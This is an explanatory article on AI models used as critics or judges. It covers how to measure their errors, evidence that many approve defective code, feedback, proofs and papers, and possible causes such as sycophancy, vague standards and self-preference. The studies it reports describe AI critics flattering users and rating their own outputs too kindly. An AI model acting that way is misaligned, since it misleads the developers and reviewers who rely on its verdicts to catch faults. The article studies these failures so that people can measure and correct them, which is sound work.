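# Designing AI critics that find real faults instead of agreeing with the work they review

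## What does an AI critic do, and when does its verdict carry information?

An AI critic is a model that reviews a piece of work and returns a verdict, a score or a list of faults. The model that produced the work is the generator. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also lists grader, evaluator, verifier and examiner as names for the critic's role, and other authors use judge, validator or reviewer. The same language model can be both critic and generator under different instructions. The survey describes an evaluation as whatever the model produces from the work and a context, usually a prompt. A critic in this sense is a model plus a prompt, so changing either one gives a different critic.

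Developers use critics to grade answers on benchmarks, to supply the reward signal for training other models, and to decide whether to accept changes to shared code. Critics already review code on a large scale. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed code changes) a day by October 2025. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

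### A code review, step by step

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) opens with the example of a faulty program meant to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both. The standard method divides the first number by the second, then repeats with the second number and the remainder until the remainder is zero. The faulty program put the remainder in the wrong place.

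Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, rejected the program and explained why using 35 and 21 as inputs. Dividing 35 by 21 leaves a remainder of 14, so the program calls itself with 14 and 21. Dividing 14 by 21 also leaves 14, so the program keeps calling itself with the same two numbers and never finishes. The model proposed making the remainder the second number in the call. The edited program returned 7, the right answer, and passed its tests.

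Anyone can check this review by redoing the division on paper, so nobody has to trust the model to accept it. The same kind of review can matter much more in production. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login system of a live service. The company's review tool flagged the change as critical, and the engineer later admitted that they would have missed the problem. This is a vendor's account of its own product. The tool lists faults and leaves approval to a person.

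### Three forms of judgment

Critics usually give their judgments in one of three forms. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) compare these forms directly in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

In pairwise comparison, the critic sees two outputs and picks the better one. Gu and colleagues report that models agree with human evaluators more closely when comparing pairs than when giving scores. The judgment is only relative, and the better of two programs may still be broken, so some designs let the critic answer "both good" or "both bad". The order of the two outputs can also affect the choice, so Pombal and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and recorded a tie if the two runs disagreed.

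In direct scoring, a critic rates one output on a numerical scale. Under a typical prompt, the model gives an answer a single number from 1 to 10 for its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The prompt doesn't define what a 7 means, so two critics with the same opinion of an answer may give it different numbers. Someone also has to choose the score at which work passes.

The third form splits the judgment into criteria, and the critic answers yes or no for each one. A criterion is one written requirement that an output either meets or violates, and a rubric is a set of criteria, sometimes with weights. IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts, has criteria such as "no commas", which a short program can check. HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chatbots, has 48,562 distinct criteria across 5,000 cases, and many of them concern matters of opinion such as tone. A criterion is atomic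 if it tests only one thing, as "no commas" does, so that it has a single yes-or-no answer. "Is accurate and concise" is not atomic, because an answer can be accurate but far too long.

A pass-or-fail review is a rubric with a single item. The simplest prompt in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) contains a written requirement, a program, and the question "Does the code meet the requirement?" The prompt "Is this good?" is also a yes-or-no question, but it omits the requirement.

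### What makes an evaluation meaningful

An evaluation is meaningful when its verdict changes with the quality of the work and a third party can check the stated reasons.

Experiments can test whether a critic's verdict tracks quality. Jin and Chen matched each of more than 700 programming requirements with a correct program and a buggy one. If a critic approves both programs or rejects both, its verdicts give no information about which one is buggy, however sensible each review sounds on its own.

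A checkable reason can be an input on which the program fails, a line number or a quotation. Part of the checking can be automatic. *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration* (2026) describes a critic that quotes the material under review in its findings, and a program that compares every quotation with the exact text. The comparison catches invented quotations, but not genuine ones that fail to support the complaint.

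Checkable reasons also help when the ground truth, the reference answer used to score a critic's verdict, is wrong. Ground truth comes from tests or people, and both can be wrong. Farrag rechecked 135 supposedly correct programs that at least one critic had rejected. Earlier checks had already shown 38 of them to be defective. Another 39 turned out to have real defects, and in 29 of those, a critic that rejected the program had named the defect. If the critics had answered only "no", it would have been much harder to tell these rejections from mistakes.

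An AI critic can describe a fault and still approve the work. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 changes to Django, a framework for building websites. Of the 290 reviews that approved a wrong change, 111 described the relevant defect in their comments. A developer who read those comments would have learned about the defect, but an automatic gate that checks only the verdict would have let it through. Some of the approvals may be defensible, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checks.

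### Counting a critic's errors

A critic that passes or fails work can err by passing a defective output (a false approval) or failing an acceptable one (a false rejection). The true positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the critic passes, and the true negative rate is the share of defective outputs that it fails. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two rates, and random guessing would score 50%.

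Suppose a generator produces 1,000 outputs, 80 of them defective, and a critic with a true positive rate of 95% and a true negative rate of 25% reviews them all. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured roughly these rates for most of the 14 models it tested.

| | Critic approves | Critic rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable outputs | 874 | 46 | 920 |
| Defective outputs | 60 | 20 | 80 |
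| Total | 934 | 66 | 1,000 |

The critic is right 894 times, an accuracy of 89.4%. Approving everything unread, which amounts to having no critic, would be right 920 times, or 92%. The critic is therefore less accurate, but its balanced accuracy is slightly better, at 60% against 50%.

Which comparison matters depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Compared with approving everything, the critic stops 20 defective outputs and blocks 46 good ones. It is worth having only if a missed defect does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a false rejection, not counting the time someone spends checking the 66 rejections. Trębacz and colleagues reason similarly about each comment their reviewer makes, weighing the expected benefit of a correct comment against the effort of verifying it and the expected harm of a false alarm.

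The table also shows how much each verdict changes the chance that an output is defective. Before the review, the chance is 8%. After an approval it is 60 in 934, or 6.4%, so an approval gives the user very little information. After a rejection it is 20 in 66, or about 30%, which is a large increase, but most rejections are still wrong. Shen and colleagues found a similarly modest benefit from approval with real code changes. If one change in six is wrong, 83.3% are correct without review. Among the changes their critics approved, 85.7% to 91.2% were correct, depending on the model and its level of effort.

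These chances depend on how many of the outputs are defective, even if the critic stays the same. If 300 of 1,000 outputs were defective, the same critic would reject 75 defective outputs and 35 good ones, and about 68% of its rejections would be correct. Precision (the share of rejections that are correct) in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to precision in another. The true positive and true negative rates do not have this problem, because each is calculated from only the defective or only the good outputs.

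Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, work out what the two rates mean for comparing generators. Let g be the share of a generator's outputs that are acceptable, TPR the true positive rate and TNR the true negative rate. The critic's approval rate is then

TPR × g + (1 − TNR) × (1 − g).

If g differs between two generators, their approval rates differ by only TPR + TNR − 1 times as much. This factor, known as Youden's J, is the critic's chance of approving an acceptable output minus its chance of approving a defective one, so it measures how much the verdict depends on quality. In the example it is 0.95 + 0.25 − 1, or 0.20. Two generators with 92% and 82% acceptable outputs would get approval rates of 93.4% and 91.4%, so a ten-point difference in quality would look like two points. Anyone who knows TPR and TNR can also invert the formula to correct a measured approval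 rate.

Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks critics in the same order as J. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases of choosing one of three critics to rank five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best critic 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy. Their argument assumes that a critic's error rates are the same for every generator, which is sometimes false. Balanced accuracy also gives false approvals and false rejections equal weight, but Shen and colleagues point out that a false approval usually does more harm at a review gate.

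### Papers that reverse the labels

The definitions above treat an acceptable output as the positive case, as Jin and Chen do. Papers on bug detection often treat a defect as the positive case instead, because the goal is to find defects. In *MARQ* (2026), which concerns the review of engineering requirements, the true positive rate is the share of real problems that the model found. Under the definitions above, that is the true negative rate.

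Reading a result under the wrong convention can reverse its meaning. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) reports a true positive rate of 0.00 for one category of problem, which means that Claude Opus 4.7 missed every problem of that kind. A reader who assumed the other convention would conclude that the model had rejected every good requirement. "Recall" in Trębacz and colleagues likewise means the share of real bugs found. The quickest way to tell which convention a paper uses is to check how it defines a false positive. Jin and Chen use the term for a buggy program that the critic accepted, while most bug-detection work uses it for a false alarm. Collot and colleagues note that reversing the labels swaps the true positive and true negative rates but leaves balanced accuracy unchanged.

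### Sycophancy, agreeableness and self-preference

Three different biases can make a critic too generous, and they call for different tests.

Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. It depends on a person whose wishes the model can infer, so the way to test for it is to keep the work fixed and change what the person seems to believe. Sycophancy can also produce false criticism. If a user insists that a correct program has a bug, a sycophantic critic may report one. Farrag, citing earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, suggests that a tendency to accept the premise of a request may be one reason models edit correct code when told to find and fix a defect.

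Agreeableness bias, or leniency, is a critic's tendency to approve whatever it reviews. Jain and colleagues define it as a high true positive rate combined with a low true negative rate. It can occur when no user has expressed an opinion, and even when a different company's model wrote the output. Overall accuracy can hide the bias when few outputs are invalid. Only about 7.5% were invalid in their human-labelled data, so a critic could miss most of the invalid outputs and still be right most of the time.

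Self-preference is a critic's tendency to overrate outputs from itself or its own model family more than it overrates others. Pombal and colleagues measure it as a ratio. They look at criteria that an output objectively fails and calculate how often the critic marks them as met, then divide the rate for the critic's own outputs by its average rate for outputs from unrelated models. A critic that wrongly passes 60% of failed criteria, whichever model wrote the output, is very lenient but has a ratio of 1, which means it has no self-preference.

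When Pombal and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether programs would pass particular tests, 97% of its verdicts were correct, but it was about 20 times as likely to miss a failure in its own programs as in those of unrelated models. High accuracy on programs from many models is therefore weak evidence that a model can review its own work.

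## How often do AI critics approve work they should reject?

Jain and colleagues found that most of the 14 critics they tested approved more than three quarters of the defective work. They tested the critics on only one task, and the models are now more than a year old. In other fields, some newer critics are equally lenient, while others are harsher than human reviewers.

### Fourteen critics and 366 student programs

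Jain and colleagues tested how well AI models judge feedback on code. They took 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments, and had 14 models fix each program and explain the mistakes line by line. The same 14 models then acted as critics, and each labelled the feedback from all 14 as valid or invalid. The critics were given the assignment, the student's code, the corrected program and the test results, and had to list the student's mistakes before classifying any feedback.

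Humans labelled feedback from six of the 14 generators. Labels for GPT-4's feedback already existed, and labelling the other five took about 200 hours. Redundant but correct feedback counted as valid. Feedback was invalid if it contained a wrong suggestion or referred to code that was not in the student's program. Of the 5,973 labelled items, 453 (7.6%) were invalid.

Most critics accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (the true positive rate) but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (the true negative rate). They also tended to miss the same items. The 14 critics unanimously accepted roughly 58% of the valid feedback, but unanimously rejected only 2% of the invalid feedback. They unanimously accepted about 26% of the invalid feedback (a figure caption in the paper gives 29%).

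High overall accuracy hid this leniency, as in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs. A critic that approves 96% of good work and rejects 25% of bad work would judge about 91% of these items correctly, just below the 92% it would get by approving everything.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest true negative rate, 53.5%, but the lowest true positive rate, 83.8%. With 7.6% of items invalid, those rates give an accuracy of about 82%, well below the lenient critic's. Its balanced accuracy is higher, at 69% against 61%. On the labelled items, it would catch about 129 more defects than the lenient critic but reject about 673 more good items, or roughly five for each extra defect caught.

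### An earlier model of leniency

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) had already described this tendency on a much simpler task. Its critics marked answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect, with reference answers for comparison. Human markers agreed with the majority human verdict 98.5% of the time, so ambiguity in the task explains few of the critics' errors. Some critics that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers still gave a generator an overall score more than 10 points away from the human score.

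To describe the direction of the errors, Thakur and colleagues used a model with two probabilities. With probability P_c, the critic judges by the standard and gives the right verdict. Otherwise it says "correct" with probability P_+, regardless of the answer. A P_+ above 0.5 means the critic is lenient. The two rates follow directly:

TPR = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P_+

TNR = P_c + (1 − P_c) × (1 − P_+)

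Adding the equations gives P_c = TPR + TNR − 1, which is Youden's J, so the model can also describe the critics of student feedback. In the table, the trivia rows start from the published estimates of P_c and P_+, and the feedback rows start from the true positive and true negative rates.

| Critic and task | P_c | P_+ | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, trivia | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96.0% | 91.0% |
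| Llama 3 70B, trivia | 0.87 | 0.90 | 98.7% | 88.3% |
| Llama 2 70B, trivia | 0.66 | 0.99 | 99.7% | 66.3% |
| JudgeLM 7B, trivia | 0.68 | 0.19 | 74.1% | 93.9% |
| Lenient critic, student feedback | 0.21 | 0.95 | 96.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, student feedback | 0.37 | 0.74 | 83.8% | 53.5% |

Llama 3 70B and the lenient critic of student feedback have similar values of P_+ but very different values of P_c. P_c is plausibly higher for trivia because the critic has an answer to compare with. The critics are generally lenient, except for JudgeLM, a model built for judging.

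In this model, the critic's approval rate is P_c × g + (1 − P_c) × P_+, where g is again the share of acceptable outputs. This is a weighted average of g and P_+, so the critic overrates any generator whose g is below P_+ and underrates any whose g is above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same switch from overrating to underrating, with a crossing point of 75% in its example. The lenient critic above would overrate almost every generator. Gemini 2.5 Pro would underrate all six labelled generators, whose feedback was valid between 86.5% and 95.4% of the time.

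Real errors are less random than those in the model. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of trivia answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of answers that were too vague, such as "Edward" and "Mary" in a list of Tudor monarchs. A low true negative rate also doesn't show why a critic approves faulty work. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judgment error, in which the critic fails to recognise a fault, from bias, in which something irrelevant to quality sways the verdict.

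### Voting, vetoes and statistical correction

A majority vote among several critics can still approve most faulty work. Jain and colleagues counted feedback as valid if at least eight of the 14 critics approved it. This vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because most of the critics were lenient. Adding critics also helps less when they make the same errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that it was worth about two independent votes.

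Rejecting an item when at least four of the 14 critics vetoed it worked better. The true negative rate rose to 30.9%, and the true positive rate was 95.5%, but more than two thirds of the invalid feedback still passed. Even a single-veto threshold would have missed the quarter of invalid items that every critic approved. The choice of four depended on human labels, so a team without labelled data cannot assume that it will suit its own critics.

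Jain and colleagues also compared how well each method estimated the share of a generator's feedback that was valid. The worst single critic underestimated this share by 17.6 percentage points for one generator. The majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points, partly because 9.7% of the critics' labels were missing or unreadable and a missing vote counted against the item. Repairing most of these labels cut the error to 4.8 points. After the same repair, the veto's largest error was 2.8 points.

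The third remedy corrects the estimate statistically, using a 14-by-14 table of how often each critic approved each generator's feedback. A regression estimates 42 unknowns, the generator qualities and critic error rates that best explain the table's 196 approval rates. Without human labels, the regression tended to reproduce the critics' bias, and its error reached 15.8 points. With labels for one generator, it did about as well as the best vote. With five labelled generators, its error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

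That last figure is an average over the six possible choices of held-out generator, while the veto's 2.8 is the worst of six, so the two are not strictly comparable. The labelled set is small only in relative terms, since it contains roughly 5,000 items from five generators. The regression corrects a generator's overall score without identifying which items are defective, so a developer can use it to choose between models but not to reject individual pieces of bad work.

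Correcting for a critic's bias is still worthwhile when the goal is an overall score. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that even a critic that agrees closely with people can lead researchers to see differences between systems where there are none. It recommends making this correction in every such comparison.

### Inflated scores in scientific peer review

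Jain and colleagues left other domains to future work. In scientific peer review, AI critics can be compared with many human judgments, particularly those from ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Human reviewers often disagree, so their judgments are an imperfect ground truth, and an AI score above the human average isn't necessarily a false approval.

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) had GPT-4o review 540 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. On a ten-point scale, it scored papers with little sign of AI-written text 1.6 points above the human reviewers, and papers with more of it 2.2 points above. GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7, so it inflated the scores of weak papers most. The second group contained more weak papers, which probably explains its larger gap.

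Human reviewers who use AI inflate scores much less. Sharma and colleagues found that AI-assisted reviews scored the same paper only about a quarter of a point higher than other reviews. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found a similar gap at ICLR 2026, with average scores of 4.43 for AI-written reviews and 4.13 for human ones.

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, tested fully automated reviews on the original submissions of 50 ICLR 2026 papers. Human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and Llama 4 and Qwen3 both gave 7.9. Humans scored the accepted papers 1.53 points above the rejected ones. The gap was 0.87 points for GPT-5 and close to zero for Llama 4 and Qwen3, so the scores from those two models were almost useless for predicting which papers the conference would accept.

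GPT-5 gave ICLR papers higher scores than human reviewers did, even though its reviews raised many criticisms. They covered 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, compared with 27% for a single human reviewer, but were more than seven times as long.

Some newer models show little of this inflation. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared LLM and human reviews of 300 ICLR 2026 papers, of which 100 were rejected, 100 were accepted as posters and 100 were accepted for talks. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the human reviewers all gave the rejected papers a median score of 4. Both models scored the papers accepted for talks lower than the humans did. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored every group higher than the humans did, and it gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8, which the scale defined as "accept, good paper".

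Changing the task can reverse a model's bias. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the existing reviews of 230 papers and asked for a final decision on each, it accepted 19.1% of the papers, while the conference had accepted 46.5%. The conference had also accepted every paper that GPT-4o accepted, so all of GPT-4o's errors were false rejections when judged against the conference's decisions.

### Finding planted errors

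Researchers can plant known errors in real papers to test AI critics without relying on reviewers' opinions. A critic that misses a planted error may still reject the paper for another reason, but the miss shows what it could overlook when approving a paper.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. When asked in one sentence for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. The machine-learning results were similar. On clean copies of the astrophysics papers, fewer than 9% of each model's complaints were clearly false. AI models made most of these judgments, and a human checked the detection results for only one paper.

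Results are comparable in other fields. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. One was a statement, removed by Litvak, that all measures had been reported. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find its 71 errors, but Litvak did not measure false alarms. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, found that their best system caught 71.6% of planted errors across eight subject areas.

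People miss many planted errors too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites controlled trials in which human reviewers found between a quarter and a third of them. The best AI critics found a larger share, but they were tested on different papers with different errors.

Critics do much better when the fault is obvious. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that the median judge among the models from 2026 it tested reacted correctly to 93% of responses containing an inserted fallacy. Zhou and colleagues give a very simple example of such a fallacy, an answer stating that the square root of 36 is 7.

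### Proofs, student work and human rights

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven AI critics with expert markers on university mathematics proofs written by five models. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%, so Maverick must have passed at least about 70% of the proofs the experts failed. This happened even though the critics had detailed marking rubrics. Claude Opus 4.5 was less lenient but still inflated scores by up to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

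In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader built specifically for proofs did not clearly lean toward leniency or harshness. It gave over a point too much credit in 10.8% of cases and over a point too little in 12.2%.

AI critics can also be too harsh, including on student work. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that a model often identified real mistakes correctly but penalised them more heavily than the teaching assistants did, and required students to spell out more of their reasoning. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI essay graders gave lower scores than people did. Jin and Chen found that critics of code often reject correct programs.

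Different critics can also err in opposite directions on the same task. In *UDHRBench* (2026), models judged whether responses violated human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar, an Arabic-focused model, missed violations more often than they wrongly reported them. Under one prompt, Fanar missed about twenty violations for every false alarm. ChatGPT raised false alarms more often than it missed violations under every prompt tested.

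## Why does a critic with vague instructions tend to agree?

A critic that cannot see a fault still has to give a verdict, so its default answer matters. In Thakur and colleagues' model, the lenient critic of student feedback defaults to approval 95% of the time, whereas a neutral critic would do so half the time. Failure to see faults explains only part of this leniency, because it doesn't explain why the critic defaults to approval so often.

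Some of that default may be reasonable. More than 92% of the student feedback was valid, so a critic that could not judge an item would usually be right to approve it. Other possible causes are how developers train models, a request that sets no standard, the critic's familiarity with the text, and assumptions built into the request. The evidence for these causes varies in strength, and much of it comes from conversations with users rather than reviews of another model's work.

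### Training

An assistant usually learns first to predict text (pre-training), then to imitate example responses to instructions (supervised fine-tuning). In the next stage, preference training, people or other models pick the better of two responses, and the developer trains the model to produce the preferred kind. Many researchers have blamed preference training for sycophancy, because people may prefer responses that agree with them.

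In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles a vague review. They asked five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. They then repeated the request with one added sentence, such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument", and had GPT-4 judge whether the new comments were more positive. The assistants gave more positive feedback when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative feedback when the user claimed to dislike it.

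Only the user's stated attitude changed, so this is good evidence of sycophancy. It doesn't show whether the original comments were already too generous, because GPT-4 compared the comments only with each other.

To find out whether preference data could be the cause, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset Anthropic had collected for training. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. The effect was small, since no feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful responses.

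In tests, the preference model for Claude 2, which scores responses during training, scored a persuasive endorsement of a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually scored it above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

Agreement is often the right response, so a preference for agreement is not always a preference for sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore checked whether each user's claim was valid. In three preference datasets, people chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, though ties in agreeableness were the most common result in all three. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims,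 the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, but slightly negative in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries. Preference data can therefore reward unwarranted agreement, but how much depends on who makes the choices and what they are asked.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation more directly by measuring sycophancy after each stage of training. The study used three small models whose developers had released intermediate versions: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). Each version took three tests. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The opinion test measures how often the model sides with the user's stated views. ELEPHANT measures how often a model giving personal advice validates the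 user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
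| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned model already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four cases, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it in four others. The largest increases came earlier, on ELEPHANT, where scores rose by 27 to 35 points between pre-training and the end of fine-tuning. OLMo 3's opinion score also rose by 11.7 points after preference training, during a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

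Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for examples that activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy. Fine-tuning examples activated it about as strongly as preference examples and were 7 to 43 times as numerous. But preferred responses activated the pattern more than rejected ones in all three model families, so preference training may still encourage sycophancy.

The results may not hold for larger models. Preference training could also have had an indirect effect, because other models that had already gone through it wrote much of the fine-tuning data. Sharma and colleagues had noted that sycophancy was present before Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, and concluded that earlier stages of training probably contributed.

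Together, these findings are strong evidence that training makes models agree with users, but only weak evidence that preference training is the main cause. All three tests by Yang and colleagues involve a user with a view or a personal stake, so they don't show how training affects a critic that reviews another model's work.

### The missing standard

A critic asked "Is this good?" hasn't been told what would justify answering no, so it has to choose its own threshold. If it takes "good" to mean clear, relevant and well organised, almost anything a current model writes will pass, including a fluent answer with a wrong result. This explanation is an inference from the wording of the question. If that inference is right, we should expect critics to apply different thresholds to the same work, and to be most generous where a task has no agreed standard.

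There is good evidence that models' thresholds differ. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ideas from a pool of 200. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the other models' selections an average of 3.50, while Mistral Large 3 gave them 6.02. With a pass mark of 5, the average selection would fail with Claude Opus 4.7 and pass with Mistral Large 3.

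These critics had a rubric describing what the scores meant, but its criteria were broad. The two most generous critics, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, also distinguished least between selections. For each quality, at least 81% of their ratings fell on two adjacent scores. There is no correct score for a set of story ideas, so the experiment cannot show which critics were too generous. Claude's low average shows that a loose standard doesn't always lead to approval.

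There is only indirect evidence that critics are most generous where standards are loose. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) estimated how much praise a user's contribution deserved, given its quality and the user's expected ability, and counted anything beyond that as excessive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9% of responses about moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% of those about economics and 0.3% about chemistry. When a user playing a teacher offered the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", the model praised its "poetic, contemplative quality".

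The economics and chemistry questions had answer keys, so the pattern fits the explanation that critics tend to agree when they have no standard to judge by. But the subjects differ in other ways, and the praise was addressed to a user, so sycophancy could also have produced the pattern.

A model that has to define a vague standard itself can end up rewarding agreement. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. They did not mention agreement, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

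They then trained a small Llama model against 20 such rubrics and against 20 that favoured the opposite values. The models trained on the first set agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the second. The gap is modest, and the researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to reward sycophancy. For 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

Critics are sometimes lenient even when they have a standard, so a missing standard cannot be the whole explanation. The critics of student feedback had test results and a corrected program, and the critics of university proofs had detailed marking rubrics. Vague instructions could plausibly cause leniency, but the evidence so far is mostly indirect. Experiments that vary the criteria while keeping the work the same test this better.

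### Familiar text and self-preference

A critic might also approve text because it resembles what the critic would write. Researchers have studied this mainly as an explanation for self-preference.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models favour their own writing because they recognise it. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare news summaries, once to choose the better one and once to identify their own. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those written by people and the other two models with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more than 90% accurate. Across the fine-tuned versions, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it favoured them.

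In a further test, the researchers labelled each summary with its source, sometimes swapping the labels. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured whichever summary carried their own label. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other dataset or for Llama 2. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation does not prove recognition causes self-preference.

A competing explanation is that critics favour predictable text. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and a model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that GPT-4 favoured low-perplexity summaries more strongly than human experts did. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that most of the models it tested favoured low-perplexity responses whether or not they had written them. If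 this explanation is right, self-preference is a side effect of favouring predictable text, and a critic could also be lenient toward other models whose writing resembles its own.

Later results suggest perplexity is at most part of the explanation. In comparisons between answers in different languages, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and a judge's preference. Correlations of that size account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation.

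Pombal and colleagues looked separately at the outputs most predictable to each judge. If familiarity explained self-preference, the bias should have disappeared within that group. On coding tasks, the judges were still 1.48 times as likely to overlook a failure in their own outputs as in those of unrelated models. On medical conversations, the ratio was 1.03, close to no bias. Recognition fitted the coding results better, as the ratio was 1.88 for outputs the judges identified as their own.

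Much apparent self-preference may arise because a model that answers a question wrongly may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote the answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing each judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35.3% chance of being the better response, and the chance it gave other models' wrong answers was only 6.5 percentage points lower. Across 16 models and nine datasets, this difficulty in recognising wrong answers accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

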